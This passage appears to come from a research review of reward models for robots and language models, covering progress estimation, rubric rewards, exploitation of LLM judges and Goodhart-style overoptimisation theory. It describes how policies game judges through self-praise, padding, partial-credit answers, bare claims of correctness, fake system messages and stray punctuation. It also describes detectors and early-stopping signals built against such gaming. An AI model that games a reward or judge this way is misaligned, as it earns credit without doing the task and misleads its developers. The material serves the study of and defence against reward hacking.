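A video contains more information than a still image, but the order of its frames can bias a model's estimates of progress. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate how much of a task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the estimates rose steadily even if the robot failed. The model seemed to rely on the order of the frames instead of what happened in them.

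Generative Value Learning (GVL) takes 30 frames from each video and shuffles all but the first, which stays in place because a video can look just as plausible backwards. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, includes a warning that the robot may be unskilled and an instruction to give a negative percentage if a frame looks worse than the start.

To check the estimates, Ma and colleagues put the frames back in order and calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and time. Progress should rise throughout an expert's video, so perfect estimates would give a correlation of 1. If five frames receive 0%, 20%, 60%, 40% and 100%, the third and fourth estimates are in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.9.

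The average correlation was 0.74 on videos from RT-1, a large robot dataset, but fell to −0.08 when the model was given each frame separately. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median was 0.12, and adding one solved example to the prompt raised it to 0.37. A low correlation is hard to interpret, because the model may have scored the video wrongly or the robot may have made no steady progress. The measure also doesn't suit tasks such as stirring, where the same movements repeat.

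GVL can detect success by accepting only videos with a correlation above 0.5. On six simulated tasks, this method was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the same model directly whether the robot had succeeded. A reward that is wrong in 29% of attempts could still seriously harm policy training.

Ma and colleagues also used the estimates to train real robots from human demonstrations, giving more weight to actions that increased estimated progress. They ran ten trials per task and counted partial successes. The score rose from 6.5 to 9 for closing a laptop but fell from 7 to 4.67 for removing gears, and the average across all seven tasks rose only from 5.4 to 5.7. The two tasks that got worse, removing gears and opening a drawer, also had the lowest correlations. The overhead camera didn't show enough detail to judge progress on either.

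### ReWiND: playing successes backwards

Researchers have since trained reward models specifically for robots. The main difficulty is that most robot recordings show a person completing the task, while a policy in training usually fails. A reward model trained only on successes may reward failures too.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, turn successes into failures by running part of the video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, reversing the last few frames makes it look as though it let go. In an ordinary demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. Suppose a video has ten frames, and the system plays six and then rewinds three:

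| Frame shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target progress | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The model learns to lower its estimate when the robot moves further from completing the task. It is also trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the target is always 0. The design marks the position of only the first frame so that the model can't infer progress from the frame numbers, a shortcut that GVL also had to block.

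The training data combine about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many laboratories, with about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting. A language model rewrites the instructions for these tasks in several ways. The policy first learns from the demonstrations, which the reward model scores, and then practises a new task given only a written instruction.

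ReWiND did about twice as well as other methods on new tasks in simulation, and improved the starting policies of a real two-armed robot fivefold. A person still had to signal success, which triggered a bonus reward. A fixed cut-off on the progress estimate wouldn't work because the estimate's range varies between new tasks. Rewinding successful attempts also can't produce every kind of failure. It can imitate dropping a cup by reversing a grasp, but it can't show the robot knocking the cup over.

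### RoboReward: changing the instruction

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) leaves most videos as they are and changes the instructions paired with them. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that task, a partial success for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot". A vision-language model describes the video, a language model proposes new instructions, and a final check rejects doubtful labels. The team also cuts successful videos short to show unfinished attempts.

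The model gives each attempt one score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). In simulation, policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no verdict, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

The data come from Open X-Embodiment and from RoboArena, a set of robot trials with real failures and human scores. The team fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 scored examples. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 videos whose labels people had checked. The table gives the average distance from the correct score for some of these models (lower is better).

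| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, which is further evidence that a stronger general model isn't always a better source of reward. The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B's error reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot.

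The first column probably makes RoboReward look better than it is. It gives each dataset equal weight, so RoboArena has little effect on the result, and the failures in the other datasets were made by the same relabelling and cutting as those in the training data. Leaving the synthetic failures out of training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's overall error from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena's real failures barely changed (0.81 with them and 0.80 without). The synthetic failures may still help with robots that RoboArena doesn't cover, but this test can't separate that benefit from the model's familiarity with how the test was made.

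The experiment on a physical robot arm is more convincing. The team trained policies on two tasks that the reward model hadn't seen, using three sources of reward, and ran 20 trials of each policy.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

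RoboReward had eight more successes than Gemini on the first task and seven more on the second, which is hard to attribute to chance. It fell short of the human reward by five and two successes, gaps too small to measure precisely with 20 trials. RoboReward was also more accurate than Gemini on the benchmark. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

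Both tasks were short, and Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work. Dopamine-Reward, the method in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), gives a process reward instead of a single final score. It also combines several camera views, because a wrist camera can show a grip that the arm hides from other angles. Its training data include more than 100,000 recordings of 350 everyday tasks, about 3,400 hours from real robots, simulators and people wearing cameras. RoboReward's benchmark doesn't include Dopamine-Reward because its developers hadn't released the model when Lee and colleagues ran their tests.

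## Rubric rewards and how policies exploit the judge

A good answer to a medical question has to be correct, complete, clear and safe, and no program can check all of that. A judge can give one overall score, but the score doesn't show which qualities it reflects. A rubric splits the judgement into written criteria that the judge checks separately. This makes the reward easier to inspect and change, but a policy can still learn to meet the criteria, or appear to meet them, without giving a better answer.

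### From written criteria to a number

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark work consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Most of the rubrics below are atomic.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the criteria. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a model wrote a rubric from the question and a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). Some human knowledge entered the reward through the reference answers, which came from experts or stronger models.

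During training, a judge reads the policy's answer and says whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula multiplies the base deficit (40), the patient's weight and 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

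The table applies four of the seven criteria, slightly shortened, to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation, calls the condition severe and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
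| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 |

The safer answer scores only slightly higher, because a weighted sum lets correct arithmetic offset a dangerous recommendation. A single wrong verdict could also reverse the order. If the judge mistakenly credited answer A with the right dose, its reward would rise to 0.77.

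Pitfall criteria have a positive weight in training, so each one has to describe good behaviour, such as "avoids misinformation". But the published rubric for the bicarbonate question lists the pitfall as not mentioning the risks of rapid correction, with a weight of −1. A program that gave this criterion a positive weight would reward the policy for leaving out the warning.

### Rubrics compared with a single score

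Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Besides the weighted sum, they tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. Compared with a rating given without a rubric, this method produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

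Another experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. The judge gave a single rating in every run, but the information it had to guide that rating differed between runs.

| What guided the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
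| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a basic rubric added about 8 points. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model was given a reference answer.

Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct. Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write may be too vague to help.

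One weakness of these results is that GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and also graded the trained policies on HealthBench. A policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors would have scored well on HealthBench too. Such exploitation can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has one correct option.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), including Gunjal and two of Gunjal's earlier coauthors, studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-generated rubrics. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another, keeping the other training settings the same.

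A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the answers with the same rubrics. Its verdicts served only as a reference and didn't affect training. The table compares the two judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on answers from the untrained policy, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
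|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% probably means that around a third of the credits this judge gave were wrong.

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 steps. They looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check, and counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it:

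exploitation rate = weight of the wrong new credits / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credits were for criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts levelled off at about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

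The exploitation rate can rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same, so the HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, are better evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%.

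The strong judge's rate of 15% to 21% is harder to interpret, because the panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of medical answers marked by experts, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro-F1 score, which averages performance on passes and fails, of 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel was therefore not clearly more accurate than the strong judge, and some of the credits it rejected may have been correct.

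### Three common mistakes

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and described what had gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues then grouped the descriptions into three types, which the table illustrates with the bicarbonate question.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a period of time, but the answer gives only the dose |
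| Assuming something the answer doesn't say | 34.6% | The answer recommends a small dose, and the judge assumes that it has explained why |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The answer discusses bicarbonate in general, and the judge credits it with the specific recommendation |

Judges accepted partial answers even though their instructions were to say yes only if an answer met every part of a criterion. Limiting each criterion to a single claim would make this mistake less likely.

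The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and these proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubrics are hard to check in general, rather than that one model has particular weaknesses. However, the same models described and sorted all the mistakes, which could have made the two judges look more alike than they are.

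### Finding when to stop

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign that training had stopped helping that didn't need any judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. The policy first answers a set of questions with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable those answers are under the same policy, with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

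If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer it would give if it could see the rubric.

Such answers make a useful target because models can follow a rubric well when they see it. With the rubric in its prompt, the medical policy scored 0.75 from the panel before training. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

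In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak-judge runs, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, and then stalled or widened. The training judge's reward did not indicate that training should stop.

The practical benefit was modest, since the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel reward, while stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13. The gap also depends on the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

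### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a strong judge wasn't enough. They compared answers to 500 prompts from the original model and from the final policy of the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

The three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. Both methods produced a clear majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges chose the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it. Judge error is unlikely to be the main cause of this reversal, because the same three models made both sets of judgements.

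The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. They had also grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

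The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

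It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could be misleading or long-winded. When a rubric mostly lists things to include, a longer answer has more chances to earn credit and loses little for its extra mistakes. As the trained policy met more "contain" criteria, it made more false claims, mainly because it made more claims overall, and the proportion that were false hardly changed.

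These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the explanation by retraining the policy with different weights. Adding more pitfalls might not be enough, because removing them made no difference in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

Even without a rubric, the judging instructions counted heavily against the trained policy's style. They required judges to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but people didn't compare the answers, so we don't know how strongly users would prefer the original.

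The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts. There, the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and judges without a rubric preferred the original on about 57% of the prompts where both methods had a clear winner.

A strong judge still helped. With the weak judge, the overall rating fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

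### Giving the judge a known bias

A real judge usually has several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a bias of their own:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. The program recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so the researchers could see when the policy began to get the bonus without improving its answers.

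Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on an instruction-following task and on health questions, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Bias | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
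| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in successful answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones had it, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, giving a ratio of 2.25. On both tasks, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, possibly because training reinforced good answers along with any feature they happened to have. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern also held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

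Most of the features spread quickly after hacking began, but the fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise hurt performance the most. The policy that learned it scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias and 31.7 before training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8.

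A test that relies on another language model can miss this kind of damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the policy trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader favored some of the same features. But the self-praising policy trained on health questions scored lower on Arena-Hard as well.

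They also built an agent that uses the policy's answers and total reward to find when hacking began. It compared early answers with later ones and detected hacking in all six runs, at or near the correct step. Simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed it in three.

The added bonus was probably larger and more consistent than most natural biases, and the "unbiased" rubric score also came from a language model. Wang and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no hacking because the policy rarely produced the rewarded features and so had little chance to discover the bonus.

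### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges make much cruder mistakes. When a program can't check a mathematical answer, developers may ask a language model whether it matches a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a single punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:" could fool many of these judges. Their mistakes can mislead training in the same way as those of judges that use rubrics.

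Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested other patterns, including gibberish and bare claims that the answer was correct. One judge accepted many of these patterns in tests, yet the policy trained with it didn't exploit them. When a more accurate judge, fine-tuned from the first, was used instead, the policy did exploit the judge.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the judge's errors are only half of the explanation. A policy can learn to use a pattern only if it sometimes produces that pattern and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

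exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

This estimates how many rewards the pattern will earn per step at the start of training. In one experiment, the policy wrote 256 answers per step and could exploit two patterns. One was to say that an advanced algorithm had shown the answer to be correct, and the other was to say that certain theorems proved it.

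| Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an algorithm | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claim about theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The judge accepted the claim about theorems more often than the claim about an algorithm, but the policy exploited the algorithm claim first, at step 60. In another run with the same judge, the policy produced a fake system message more often than the claim about theorems (1.87% against 1.40%). The judge accepted the fake message only 30% of the time, and the policy ended up exploiting the claim about theorems instead.

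### Testing the prediction

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns naturally. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 cases in 174,760 answers, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of 14 known patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the training data, depending on the run. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

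The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy began exploiting a pattern in 12 of those runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the policy began exploiting it.

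Testing the judge alone still gives good warning of which patterns a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured how well exposure and the judge's acceptance rate each separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, exposure scored 0.974 and the acceptance rate alone scored 0.937. Exposure's main advantage is that it predicts which weakness the policy will exploit first.

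The exposure figures also help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original. In the new experiment, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

A larger or newer judge isn't necessarily safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems. xVerify-0.5B-I, a much smaller model built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

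Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In six of them, they added only two patterns to the fine-tuning data, and exposure correctly predicted the winner and roughly when it would take off. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure predicted the winner in three. Blocking the previous winner delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy found another pattern to exploit.

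### Why hard prompts were more vulnerable

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. GRPO gives a success more weight when the other answers in its group fail, and an accepted pattern received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came partly from different datasets, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

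Exposure predicts which pattern a policy will exploit first, but another may replace it later. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, answers using a pattern that the judge accepts more often earn an above-average reward. In three of the four runs where the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower acceptance rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. The judge's most serious weakness may therefore matter more with longer training, if the policy still produces the pattern that exploits it.

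The experiment used one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers and patterns that the researchers had added. In the control runs without added patterns, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. The results therefore don't show how often such exploitation begins naturally, and a larger policy might find patterns that aren't on the list.

Lyu and colleagues didn't test rubric judges, where exploitation can be less obvious. A policy can earn undeserved credit without producing a strange string if its ordinary answers meet half of a criterion and the judge accepts that as enough. Developers could still sample answers before training and count the credits that a stronger judge rejects, which would measure the policy's habits and the judge's errors together. Zhang's similar count for weak code tests predicted which exercises would later produce the most false positives.

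## Why optimising a proxy can lower the true reward

Tests, reward programs and judges have different weaknesses, but policies trained on each have gained reward without doing the task better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Later work has established when a proxy can fail this way and how much optimisation it takes to cause the failure.

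### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. In symbols, there must be two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic.

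| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

If a robot starts out cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic, both its proxy reward and its true reward rise. If it starts out cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, switching to the attic still raises its proxy reward but lowers its true reward from 2 to 1.

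If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom, and the robot's choice of rooms is fixed, any choice with a higher proxy reward has at least as much true reward. But the robot might also act at random. If it cleans only the attic, and only half the time, its average proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

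Skalse and colleagues proved that when action probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward unless both rank all the policies the same way. This excludes rewards that are the same for every policy. The result still holds when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If each policy is a point on a map, with the proxy reward rising to the north and the true reward rising to the north-east, then moving west-north-west raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a direction always exists unless the two rewards rise in exactly the same direction. Potential-based shaping creates no such direction because it adds the same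 amount to every policy's return.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It does not extend to finite lists of policies, for which an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The exception for finite lists is of little help with neural networks, because their action probabilities change gradually during training.

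However, a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition counts every pair of policies, including ones that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change instead. Its proxy reward ranks those two policies wrongly, but this is not a concern because training the robot to wash dishes would never lead it to the climate policy. Experiments are needed to find out how soon a proxy fails in practice.

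### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They treated the large model's score as the true reward and the smaller model's score as the proxy.

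The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true reward followed this formula:

true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets the later damage. Multiplying out gives ad − bd², whose slope is a − 2bd. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b), where the true reward peaks at a²/(4b). At twice that distance, d = a/b, the gain is back to zero.

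The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2, or about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, because a larger choice can only improve the best score.

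For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula worked better:

true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Its slope, a − b − b log d, is zero at the peak, where d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice for best-of-n sampling. The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

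Gao and colleagues tried several formulas before choosing these, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

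A KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, much as ending training early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Later tests of the law

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

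Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) studied how the peak in true reward depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of preference comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M.

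If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and both fitted clearly better than M or √M. Aouad and colleagues also derived the relationship mathematically. Their result implies that the safe KL divergence grows only with log M, so a policy can soon exceed this limit even with a large set of labels.

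All three studies used a model's judgement as the true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the further gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Why correlation doesn't survive optimisation

Random noise in a proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true reward, so choosing answers with higher proxy scores still helps.

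The true reward falls only if the proxy becomes misleading at high scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text stops being useful.

Ordinary checks, such as measuring the proxy's correlation with the true reward, can miss this kind of error. Suppose the two rewards are equal for 999 of 1,000 recorded answers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last answer has a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5. The correlation over all 1,000 is still 0.95, but a policy that maximises the proxy will learn to give the last answer every time.

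*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers. The true reward was higher when journeys were shorter, and the proxy was average speed. In normal traffic, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But the self-driving cars, which were trained only on the proxy, learned to block the slip roads. This kept average speed high because traffic already on the motorway moved freely, but the cars stuck behind the blockage never finished their journeys.

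The table gives the true reward in all five of their environments, as the median of five runs.

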